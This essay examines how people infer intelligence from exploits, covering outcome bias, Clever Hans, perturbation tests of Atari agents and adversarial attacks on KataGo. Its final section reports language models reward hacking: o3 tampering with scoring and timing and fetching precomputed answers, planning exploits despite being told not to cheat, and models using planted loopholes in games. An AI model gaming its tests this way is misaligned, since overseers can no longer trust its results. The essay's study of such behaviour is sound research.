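Ullman and colleagues explain their intelligence ratings by novelty. People know that humans cheat and may think it unintelligent, but they don't expect a robot to cheat, so one that does seems more sophisticated than they had assumed. Ullman and colleagues suggest testing this by having people meet the robot repeatedly, since the effect should fade once its cheating is no longer new. Novelty could plausibly explain the small rise in rated intelligence, but it can't explain why people see an agent in the robot, because a robot that throws a match is also novel.

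The results favour an explanation specific to cheating to win over one based on norm-breaking in general or surprise alone. They don't show that people have a special detector for cheating, since reasoning about goals or looking for someone to blame would produce much the same pattern. Yasuda and colleagues' cheating robot also differed from the rude ones in a way unrelated to rules. The curse or insult was identical each time, which may have seemed mechanical, while the cheating changed with the player's hand.

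A robot may not need to break the rules for people to see it as rational. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people defend four towers against a wheeled robot that tried to knock the towers down. For some players, the robot used deceptive moves that the rules allowed. Players generally accepted the robot as a rational agent that aimed to win, and most of those it tried to deceive thought it was able to deceive. This fits the idea that people respond to behaviour that visibly serves a goal.

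### From a cheating robot to an exploit

If people reason about goals, an exploit should affect them much as a robot's cheating does, because both are strange actions that raise a score. But the robots in these experiments broke rules that the players or viewers knew. Uttich and Lombrozo's inference works only if the agent had some reason to follow the norm and a stronger reason to break it. The boat's program had no reason to finish the race, so the inference doesn't apply to it.

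People also planned the robots' behaviour, whereas nobody planned the boat's circuit of the lagoon. Yasuda and colleagues decided in advance that their robot would cheat, and a hidden researcher operated it. Players who thought the cheating was deliberate were wrong only about who had planned it.

NAO also has a head and arms and announces its wins aloud, so people may see a mind in it more readily than in a program. People also saw intentions or a rational opponent in the lamps and the wheeled robot, which aren't humanoid, but these too moved about in the same room as the player. Biswas and Murray (2025), in *Robots Playing Fair?*, had 71 people play rock, paper, scissors with either the humanoid robot Pepper or the voice assistant Alexa. People trusted Pepper significantly more, and its visible actions contributed to a sense that the game was fair. If a body can change how people judge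 fairness, the reactions to a cheating robot may not apply to a program that people know only from a video or a news story.

No published experiment seems to have shown people an exploit that an optimizer found and measured what they concluded about the system. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two groups could watch the boat in the lagoon, but only one group would be told how many attempts came before. Both groups would then predict how well the program would do if someone moved the targets.

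The closest experiments tested how people judge game-playing programs, but not how they judge exploits. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants watched video clips and judged how well programs played and whether they needed help. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts watched two programs play and tried to tell which one had a malfunction. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched videos of programs during training and made inferences about how the programs learned. Those viewers saw some of the training, which the video of the boat doesn't show.

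## Experiments on how people judge ability from a single success

People who call a program clever because of an exploit are usually judging it on one result. They have to decide whether the result came from skill or luck, and whether the skill would help with other tasks. Psychologists have studied such judgements about doctors, gamblers and cartoon mice more often than about AI.

### Good plans and lucky finds

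Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, made animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the maze's layout but not where the treat is, and the treat is equally likely to be anywhere. An efficient mouse visits the rooms in an order that should keep the search short. It can still find the treat in the last room, while a mouse that chooses poorly may find it immediately.

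In the first experiment, 12 people at a Canadian university watched 30 films and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. Luck made almost no difference to their ratings of efficient mice, which averaged 4.7 if the mouse found the treat quickly and 4.6 if it had to search everywhere. Ratings of mice that found the treat by a lucky guess averaged 3.9.

The second experiment had 30 judges, whom the researchers recruited online. In about half of its 40 films, the mouse chose a room and the film stopped before it found the treat. This time the judges fell into two groups. Nineteen went by the mouse's strategy and 11 by the outcome, with these average ratings:

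| What the film showed | Judges who went by strategy | Judges who went by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient search, treat found quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Efficient search, treat found late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Lucky guess | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Efficient choice of room, no ending | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Inefficient choice of room, no ending | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetful, inefficient mouse | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Kryven and colleagues sorted the judges by their ratings, so the ratings were bound to differ between the groups. The judges' own explanations are better evidence. One judge looked at whether the mouse "checked every nook and cranny", another at how long it took to find the treat. Two raters independently classified these explanations, and all eight judges whom both raters classified as judging by outcome were in the outcome group. With only 30 judges, the split of 19 to 11 is a rough guide to how common each approach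 is.

Someone who judges ability by outcome would probably be impressed by the Qbert network, at least in a game where its score climbs to almost a million. Someone who judges by strategy would probably be less impressed, because the network hops about apparently at random, which doesn't make sense given what a player could know. The boat in CoastRunners could fool both judges. Circling the three targets collects points efficiently, so even the judge of strategy may credit the program with a good plan, although the route came from training.

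Kryven and colleagues suggest that some judges credited the lucky mouse with a skill they couldn't see, such as a good sense of smell. These judges would have been right in a way, because the researchers simulated luck by giving the program correct information about where the treat was. On film, a mouse that knows where to go looks the same as one that guesses correctly. Training also gives a program something that viewers can't see, though this may be only a tendency to make certain moves.

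### Outcome bias

It is reasonable to give a mouse some credit for a quick find if it may have hidden knowledge. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tried to rule out this justification by telling people everything the decision-maker knew. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

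Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the difference smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

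Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. In the later experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, people mostly said that one should take the outcome into account, with an average answer above 4 out of 5 in every group. Many people who judge a decision by its result therefore do not think they are making a mistake.

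Baron and Hershey also tested whether a good outcome raises expectations of a physician's later decisions. They asked 29 students to predict how competent each physician would be at making decisions in future. The instructions said that the hospital's staff performed the operation, so the physician's surgical skill could not matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, students who said that outcomes were irrelevant still rated physicians 3.4 points higher on average after a good outcome. The effect was small, and in 62 percent of the comparisons the outcome made no difference to the rating.

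In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mystery deck had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew a card from the mystery deck, put it back, and then switched to the ordinary deck.

Switching was a mistake if the first card was red. If every mixture was equally likely at first, one red card raises the chance that the next card from the mystery deck is red to about two thirds, compared with one half for the ordinary deck. After a black card, the chance falls to about one third, so switching was right. The classmate who lost twice had therefore chosen better than the one who won twice. But of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and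 only 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Some participants seem to have regarded luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which resembles crediting the mouse with a sense of smell. Success may also draw people's attention to the arguments for a decision. Baron and Hershey found some evidence for this, but only in some of their cases. The same could easily happen with exploits, because a viewer who knows that a strange move worked can usually find a good reason for it.

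People who see an exploit usually know less than these participants did. They rarely know the search budget, so it is sensible for them to treat success as some evidence of ability. Baron and Hershey call judging by results a generally useful rule when people have little other information. But their experiments give reason to doubt that supplying the missing facts would fully correct the impression. Someone who learns how many games of Qbert the optimizer played may still think too highly of the network.

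### When people can read the program

Viewers might rely less on a single result if they could see how a program works. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught people a simple language of blocks, such as "move forward" and "if path to left", that steer a robot through a maze. About 60 percent of the participants had never programmed, but they soon answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly. Participants then watched pairs of programs run on the same maze, with the code beside the video, and chose the better program in each pair.

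In some pairs, the robots behaved alike and only the code showed that one program could solve many more mazes. For example, one program turned right wherever it needed to, while another, with almost the same code, always turned right twice in a row, so it could solve only mazes with a straight path to the goal. In the first experiment, about 200 participants chose the program that could solve more mazes 62 percent of the time. The result was the same in a second experiment, which had 323 participants after exclusions. People therefore care to some extent about what a program could do in other mazes, even when the instructions don't mention it.

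When Bigelow and Ullman asked another group which of two programs would solve more mazes, only 63 percent of choices were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In other pairs, the two programs could solve about equally many mazes, but one reached the goal faster in the maze on screen. Although participants could see the code, they chose the faster program 60 percent of the time, so they tended to treat speed in one maze as a sign of success in others.

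These programs had only a handful of blocks. The Qbert network is far larger, and a viewer who read its parameters would learn nothing about how well it would do in another game.

### From one answer to another

A language model can attempt almost any question, so its users must constantly guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these guesses. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests, on subjects from mathematics and law to reasoning puzzles. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements.

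For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other at all, so the researchers had to train a program to find pairs where it did. The changes that did occur were consistent, and a fairly small language model could predict them from the text of the two questions. So people do not generally conclude from one correct answer that a model can do everything. They seem to consider whether the two questions are related. But a correct answer to an exam question is not very surprising, and an exploit that no human has thought of may have a stronger effect. Participants also estimated only the chance of success on particular questions, and someone who leaves all those estimates unchanged might still conclude that the model is clever.

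*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the survey, since someone who thinks abilities are correlated should revise many estimates after one answer. Perhaps people in the survey already expected the models to do well, so they learned little from a correct answer.

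Even a reasonable guess about what a system can do can mislead when its abilities don't follow the human pattern. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that people learn before it. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But suppose a user trusts the first only with arithmetic and the second with all three subjects, and splits their questions equally among the subjects they trust each model with. The first model is always right, while the second is wrong a third of the time.

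The researchers found signs of this problem in real models of the time, such as GPT-4. They used their data to predict which questions people would trust each model with after a short interaction. When mistakes did little harm, people's expectations suited the larger models better. When mistakes did serious harm, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident in the largest ones. These results were calculated from predicted beliefs, and no one in the study deployed the models. Later models may also have fewer of the gaps in ability that people failed to expect.

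How far a good impression spreads also depends on what is at stake. In the translation study by Mao and colleagues, more faithful translations of simple stories raised people's ratings of the system's intelligence and their trust in its performance, but didn't reliably make them more willing to give it personal information.

### When one ability is a guide to others

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call inferring broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task a "fallacy of composition". Their example is a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans. A doctor may assume it is good at diagnosis in general, although it could fail with rarer diseases or different groups of patients.

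Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes readers more likely to mistake a model's narrow skill for a general ability. Many language models produce a chain of thought, a text that sets out intermediate steps before the final answer. It often reads like a person thinking a problem through, although it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. They say this encourages readers to attribute human mental capacities to the model. Because human skills often rest on capacities that serve many purposes, readers then assume that the model's skills do too. Readers who think about how a model works should be less inclined to do this.

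Lack and colleagues argue this but did not test it in an experiment. The studies they cite mostly concern whether people accept a system's advice on the task at hand. In one, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and remarked that "the model must know something I don't". They deferred to the model on that task, but this doesn't show that they expected it to do well at anything else. Visible reasoning can also have the opposite effect, as when it revealed that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had misunderstood the off-switch. The argument also can't explain why people were impressed by the boat or the Qbert network, which produced no reasoning to read.

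The word "fallacy" is also too strong for many cases. Inferring one ability from another is sound if the two go together, as they often do in people. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores on two tests have a correlation of *r*, people who are *z* standard deviations above average on one will typically be about *r* × *z* above average on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on one test will typically be about one above average on the other. A stranger who works out an obscure loophole in a video game is therefore likely to be good at other puzzles. They have probably also mastered the game, since beginners rarely discover such loopholes.

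Neither assumption is safe for a program that an optimizer has trained on one task. The Qbert network found its bug around the time it learned to finish the first level. Its training rewarded only points in Qbert, so there is little reason to expect it to play Pong well, let alone do anything outside Atari games. Abilities correlate in people, who all have similar brains and years of varied experience, but that correlation doesn't apply to this network.

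This contrast may be out of date. A current language model learns from text on almost every subject and uses the same network to write code, solve equations and answer medical questions. Better models tend to be better at many of these tasks at once, so a success by such a model is better evidence of its other abilities than a success by the Qbert network. The finding that people's expectations suited larger models better when mistakes did little harm gives this view some support.

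But a correlation across models mainly helps predict which model will do better overall. It helps less in predicting which tasks a good model will fail at, as the calculus example shows. The correlation also depends on scores that mostly reflect the ability to do the tasks. If a language model passes a programming test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, its score is poor evidence that it can program. Finding the flaw may have taken real skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, and that skill could well carry over to other tasks. To judge how far it would carry over, an observer has to know how the model found the flaw, which can't be learned from the score.

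## Tests on the machines: changing the task to see what was learned

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten presented a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A panel of experts watched in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans could still answer when strangers asked the questions, so secret signals from von Osten couldn't explain the performance. But Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to the questioners' unconscious movements. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened up when the taps reached the right number.

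More ordinary performances would not have revealed this, because the horse could nearly always see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst had to ask questions when it could not. A perturbation test likewise separates things that normally occur together in a program's task, and it also works without access to the program's internals. The Qbert network was given a similar test by accident. Its games began with a varying number of idle steps, which was apparently enough to make it miss the bug and score low in 22 of 30 games.

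Hans did have a remarkable ability, which was reading human posture. People had credited the horse with a different one.

### The Breakout tunnel

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described a network called DQN that had learned to play the game from the screen image. They reported that it had discovered a long-term strategy of digging a tunnel at the side of the wall and sending the ball through to destroy many bricks from behind. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this one of the most high-profile cases of explaining a program's behaviour in human concepts. The tunnel is legitimate play, not an exploit, but it can lead people to the same conclusion, that the program worked something out about the game.

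If a network has learned how paddles, balls and bricks interact, it should still play well when someone moves them slightly. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained networks on ordinary Breakout with A3C, a newer method than DQN, then had them play altered versions without further training. When the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, the network that received only the screen image averaged 0.6 points. It averaged 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 when the only bricks were a group that reappeared elsewhere after each hit. The researchers' own program, which learns rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan, averaged 36.3 points in the ordinary game, 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

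These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score in the ordinary game, so nobody can tell how far it fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what researchers commonly use for Atari games, so it may not have been much good to begin with. And they were comparing it with a rival system that they had built themselves, which received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. (They did give one version of A3C similar information, and it averaged 11.1 points with the raised paddle.)

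In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an A3C network that scored 302 in ordinary Breakout after 43 million frames. They then changed only the background, mostly in ways a human player would hardly notice. The network scored 3 with a brick-sized rectangle added, 2 with green lines, and 0 with either diagonal lines or a square that moved from time to time.

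Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel itself, which none of these tests did. They used a network of their own and measured its saliency maps, not its play. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur one small patch of the screen at a time and see how much the output changes. In one frame, the map lit up around a tunnel, as expected if the network was aiming at it. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, moving the tunnel to the other side, it did not light up in the same way. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel stood out more on the right and less on the left. The network was therefore responding at least partly to a place on the screen.

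This counts against the idea that the network had a general concept of a tunnel, but it doesn't show how the network played. Atrey and colleagues argue in the same paper that saliency maps are an unreliable guide to behaviour, so changes in a map must be unreliable too. A more direct test would be to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes through it.

They also checked how often researchers test such explanations. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about what game-playing programs were doing. Only 3 of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence, and for one of these the researchers had merely collected more maps. Some claims would be hard to test by any method, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Even these specialists, writing for other specialists, explained what they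 saw in terms of what the program had supposedly grasped.

### Memorised routes

Many Atari games start the same way every time and respond identically to the same moves, so a network can do well by learning something close to a fixed route. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines, avoiding five enemies, and earns points the first time they cross each segment. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game so they could change the board before play began.

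In one example, the researchers filled in one segment, as if the player had already walked along it. This put the network slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of its original value. In further tests, they filled in between one and four of the 88 segments or moved the player's starting position. The network then mostly stood still and often lost without completing a segment. The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, and in the altered games its estimates were consistently too high.

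Filling in segments or randomizing the starting position didn't make the game much harder. New networks that Witty and colleagues trained from scratch under those conditions earned 77 and 90 percent of the normal reward, respectively. But a network trained with some enemies removed earned only 14 percent, so the original network's poor results in that condition are less informative.

In Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiments, the displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency maps as the player's own figure, a possible clue to what such a network relies on. When they changed only that score, making it jump to a random value or return to zero every few steps, the network did worse, typically because its player died early. People don't need to read the score to avoid an enemy. But if a network follows nearly the same route every time, the score rises at the same points and could serve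 as a marker of its position. Atrey and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is similar: the network may have learned a lookup table that links scores to moves. The saliency maps hardly changed as play got worse, so they would not have revealed the problem.

How much a network memorises depends partly on how it is trained. When Witty and colleagues began each practice game with 50 random moves, so that the network encountered more varied situations, its reward in the altered games almost doubled.

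A simpler precaution is to make the game less predictable. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, recommend that the game ignore the player's latest choice a quarter of the time and repeat the previous move. According to earlier work they cite, this drastically affects programs that rely on a fixed sequence of moves but doesn't hurt DQN. But Witty and colleagues' network was an improved DQN, so a network that can recover from a wrong move may still fail when a line is already filled in.

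Toromanoff and colleagues also question calling these programs "superhuman." The usual scale sets random play at 0 percent and a particular human player's score at 100 percent. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, has a median score of about 200 percent across the games. But when they set the world record at 100 percent instead, the median fell to 4.2 percent.

### Making the games easier

A wall in the middle of Breakout makes the game harder for people too, so a lower score doesn't prove that a network never learned to play properly. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly avoided this problem by making the games easier, or by changing details that shouldn't matter. They did this by overwriting values in the console's memory. These are typical scores for networks trained with three well-known methods, before and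 after some of the changes:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
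| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The Pong result is the closest parallel to Clever Hans. The opponent's paddle normally moves up and down with the ball, so a network can estimate the ball's height by watching the opponent. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that networks do this. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would think the network is following the ball. When the opponent stands still, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height, and the DQN and PPO networks lose heavily to an opponent that should be easier to beat.

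In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey. Punching monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that the networks prioritize this over the rescue. Without the monkeys, the way to the joey is safe, but the networks score almost nothing. This case resembles the CoastRunners boat more than Pong. The game rewarded something other than what its makers presumably cared about, and the networks' apparent skill at Kangaroo was largely skill at punching monkeys.

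Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people play 15 of the games, with at least 8 people per game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original and then the altered version for 15 minutes each. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary networks, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks stayed fixed. People also had years of experience with roads, balls and enemies. The networks' 200 million frames equal over 900 hours of play at the console's normal speed, but all in a single game. Still, the results show that high scores in the original games are poor evidence of a flexible understanding of them. The paper's title makes a broader claim, though a footnote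 defines "intelligence" there as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

To test whether strong programs also break so easily, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human. They trained an attacking program, or adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from the results. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but during training it could also look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

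The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. It seems to misjudge whether a group is safe when the group forms a ring. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring, and found that the network's activity began to differ strongly at one layer.

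KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the attackers then trained new adversaries. The table's middle column gives the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

| KataGo and its opponent | Positions per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| After the first repair, same adversary | 32 | 0% |
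| After the first repair, adversary with more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| After the first repair, adversary with more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| After a further repair in 2024, new adversary | 65,536 | 56% |

Some of these rates come from only 40 or 50 games, but each repair clearly worked against the attack it was designed for and failed against a new version of it. The last figure comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), which notes that a human could easily handle the new ring positions.

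People can also carry out the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be all but certain to beat anyone.

The adversary, itself produced by an optimizer, has learned one exploit that makes KataGo lose, but it plays Go badly and human amateurs beat it. Someone who saw only its results against KataGo would take it for the best Go player in the world. This may be the clearest demonstration that an exploit doesn't imply wider ability, since here it doesn't even imply skill at the same game.

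KataGo still beats the best human players in ordinary games, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from these defeats that it can't play Go. Pfungst's tests, by contrast, showed that Hans couldn't do arithmetic at all. The adversary also trained against a fixed version of KataGo for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor, and no human player has had to face an opponent who prepared in that way.

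### When failure hides an ability

The psychologist Chaz Firestone objected more generally, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), that a test score can understate a machine's competence as well as overstate it. A machine may fail because of a superficial obstacle, such as the form in which it receives the problem, and people also fail when a test puts such obstacles in their way. Firestone recommended giving humans and machines the same limitations where possible, and otherwise adapting the task to each, as psychologists do when they compare different species.

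The second half of Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout experiment supports this. They trained another network to redraw each altered frame so that it looked like the original game, then gave the redrawn frames to the same playing network that had scored between 0 and 3, without training it any further. It now scored 362 with the rectangle, 338 with the diagonals and 300 with each of the other two backgrounds. The playing network had kept its skill at Breakout but couldn't use it when the picture looked unfamiliar. The researchers did use game scores to decide which version of the redrawing network to keep, but that network only produced pictures and never chose a move.

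The network had learned to play well from pictures of a certain kind, which is narrower than what a human player learns but a good deal more than nothing. Someone who looked only at the first half of the experiment could easily have concluded that it had learned only a set of pictures.

People also did notably worse at Ms. Pac-Man in Blüml and colleagues' study when the maze had a different layout. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been tired, or may have settled on a safe path that didn't work in the new maze. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second is much like the fixed route that the Amidar networks may have learned, and nobody would conclude from it that the participants didn't understand mazes. The networks' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell much further than people's, so there is still a difference between people and programs, but it is one of degree.

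Firestone's objection doesn't apply to every failure. In the altered Pong, the ball and the network's own paddle looked and moved as before, and only the opponent behaved differently. A network that needs to see the opponent to return the ball lacks part of what people mean by being able to play Pong.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts from a prediction. Atrey and colleagues recommend a falsifiable statement of which feature of the game matters, what the network has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. For the boat in CoastRunners, the prediction could be that if the program has learned that targets reappear, it will find and circle them after someone moves them to another part of the lagoon.

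The tester then needs the same program's score before the change, which is missing from Kansky and colleagues' comparison. The tester also needs to show that the new version is no harder. Witty and colleagues checked this by training new networks on the altered game, and Blüml and colleagues by having people play it. If moving the boat's targets makes the game no harder, a new program trained with the moved targets should soon do about as well as the old one did before the move.

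If the boat then fails, the tester still has to find out why. Recolouring the water while leaving the targets in place would show whether any visible change is enough to make the program fail. If it is, redrawing the image as Gamrian and Goldberg did would show how much skill remains. Removing the exploit altogether instead measures the score gap, which is how much of the score depended on the exploit.

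Successes should be interpreted as carefully as failures. A boat that finds the moved targets has passed one test, but it might still fail if the targets took longer to reappear. Comparisons with people should also give both sides the same opportunity to adapt. If human players have 15 minutes to get used to a change, a program that can learn should have some practice too.

### More general agents

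Newer game-playing programs do somewhat better on these tests. In Blüml and colleagues' 2025 results, IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above that of professional game testers, though Toromanoff and colleagues consider that benchmark too low. Programs that first convert the screen into a list of objects, with their positions and sizes, were mostly unaffected by changes of colour. One such program, which picks its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30 percent of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But the object-based programs still failed on most changes to the gameplay. A program's design made more difference than its training method.

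Each of these programs learned a single game, so their failures don't show that language models, which are trained far more broadly, would fail in the same way. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the grid boat race, for example, Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps within 50 steps, while Leike and colleagues' networks had practised for a million steps.

Language models are harder to test in this way because it is difficult to know what would be new to them. Witty and colleagues could be certain that their network had never started with a line filled in, since the original game doesn't allow it. But a language model's training text may include descriptions of old games, their bugs and the altered versions that researchers have published. If the model copes with a known variation, it may have adapted to the change or may have been trained on a description of it, so testers need newly invented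 changes. Blüml and colleagues expect a similar problem with their collection of more than 200 variations, because developers may build agents to do well on those in particular.

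## Language models that exploit their tests: observation and dispute

The networks that learned Breakout or Pong could each play only one game, so a clever trick was no reason to think them generally intelligent. Current language models are much broader, but the evidence for their breadth does not come from exploits. In July 2025, for example, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Human graders marked the written proofs, so the models had little opportunity to exploit a scoring program.

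An exploit neither proves nor disproves general intelligence. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long data-processing and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks correctly, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but Claude's exploit rate was 0 and o3's was 11.8 percent. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveys several comparisons of this kind and finds that their results conflict on whether more capable models exploit their tests more often. People therefore argue less about whether a language model's exploit shows general intelligence than about what skill it took and whether the model did it on purpose.

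### METR's observations

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave recent models tasks in programming and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which models altered the tests, looked up stored answers or tampered with the scoring. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program fetched the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

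o3 did something of this sort in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks. On another, where it could read all of the scoring code, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30 percent, and on one task it eventually happened in every run. METR first looked for suspiciously high scores. When its staff then read every run of the affected tasks, they found many more cases, because many attempted exploits had failed. Someone who hears only about the successes will overrate o3's skill at this too.

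METR argues that o3, unlike the CoastRunners boat, could know that it was exploiting its task. METR showed o3 one of its own plans for an exploit and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably judged its exploits to be in line with what the user wanted, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. o3 therefore had access to information that the boat lacked, but it gave these answers afterwards, to a pointed question. They show that o3 can recognise such a plan as unwanted, but not that it did so while making the plan.

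METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each wording. o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when told not to cheat, and 70 percent when told not to reward hack. When told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, it planned one in 95 percent. With so few runs, these differences may be due to chance, but the instructions clearly didn't stop the behaviour. METR concludes that o3 understands what users want and is misaligned with their goals. It also mentions the milder possibility that models treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

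### Planted loopholes in 21 games

METR's staff had to judge whether a run contained an exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made this easier by planting the loopholes. They took 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the models access to a set of files. Depending on the game, the files contained the solution, buggy game code, the opponent's private instructions, or a place to insert text that the opponent would read. Software recorded whether a model used any of them. Each of 12 models played five runs of every game, with three rounds per run, and a run counted as hacked if the model used a loophole in any round.

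The models hacked 17.2 percent of runs on average, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate varied even more by type of loophole, averaging 34.8 percent for bugs and 3.8 percent for inserting text.

Roth and colleagues counted wins without hacking separately, and these averaged 52.1 percent. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the hack rate and the rate of wins without hacking is about 0.33, and it drops to about 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4. The hack rate is therefore a very poor guide to how well a model plays honestly. The comparison is rough, because if a model hacks mainly in hard games, its honest play is measured mostly on easy ones.

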